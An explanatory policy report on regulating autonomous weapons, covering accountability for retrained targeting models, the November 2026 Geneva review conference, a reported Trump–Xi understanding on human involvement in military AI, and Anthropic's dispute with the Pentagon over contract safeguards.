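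An error in an update may be harder to trace than a wrong address, because it can come from thousands of labels and several rounds of retraining. The December draft would require states to have effective ways to investigate and report possible violations of the law. For learning models, that should include keeping every version, its test results and the name of the person who released it.

Stop Killer Robots argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. This is persuasive in the commander's case, because it would be unfair to blame commanders for a change they didn't know about. A sensible rule would make the officer who releases an update during a mission responsible for its foreseeable errors until the commander accepts it. If an American team sent the update to an Australian drone, Australia would still be responsible for the attack.

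### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the group's report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, though the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support.

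The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked such a mandate. Instead, the states gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international agreement. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has drafted it.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are reasonable. The group must now draft an agreement, whereas before it only had to produce a list of elements. But no government has promised to be bound by the result, and the disputed wording on learning and human control is open to change again.

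A binding rule from these talks is very unlikely before the end of 2028, and states would then have to ratify it. A model that engineers retrain every week would go through 104 versions in two years. Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside these talks, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty wouldn't bind the largest military powers if they didn't join, but it could still set a common standard for the states that did, including rules for models they share.

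### What did Trump and Xi agree?

As the Geneva conference was ending, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Bessent counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

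If the account is accurate, the understanding appears broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It matters politically because the two countries lead the world in AI. But "involve" is weaker than "control". A commander who launches a drone is involved in what it does, and so, in a loose sense, is an engineer who labels its training pictures. Bessent's description would therefore allow almost any form of retraining, including an update the commander doesn't know about.

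It also comes from only one of the two governments. The understanding would mean much more if both governments published the same text and explained which decisions it covers. Still, it suggests that Washington is more willing to endorse human involvement as a principle than to accept it as a legal duty.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit how armed forces use its models. Anthropic's Pentagon contract included safeguards against using its Claude language models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Claude is a general-purpose model, not a target recognition model for a drone, but a dispute over these safeguards raised the question of who decides when AI is reliable enough to attack without human involvement.

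On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models weren't yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, although he accepted that such weapons might eventually be needed for defence. The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command, not a supplier's terms, should determine how it uses AI. It also said it didn't want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

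The Pentagon has a good argument that the government, not the developer, should decide how the military uses a model. Elected officials answer to voters and Congress, while a company can change its terms without asking either, and commanders need to know that their software will work during a war. But the authority to decide doesn't make a model reliable, and the developer may know more than the Pentagon about how the model fails. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit, because American law doesn't generally prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon hasn't clearly defined its own standard of human judgment.

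Even if Anthropic was right about reliability, a contract clause is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy from a company that doesn't ask for one. A supplier also can't easily add a limit later through an update, because Trump's June memorandum requires government approval for material changes.
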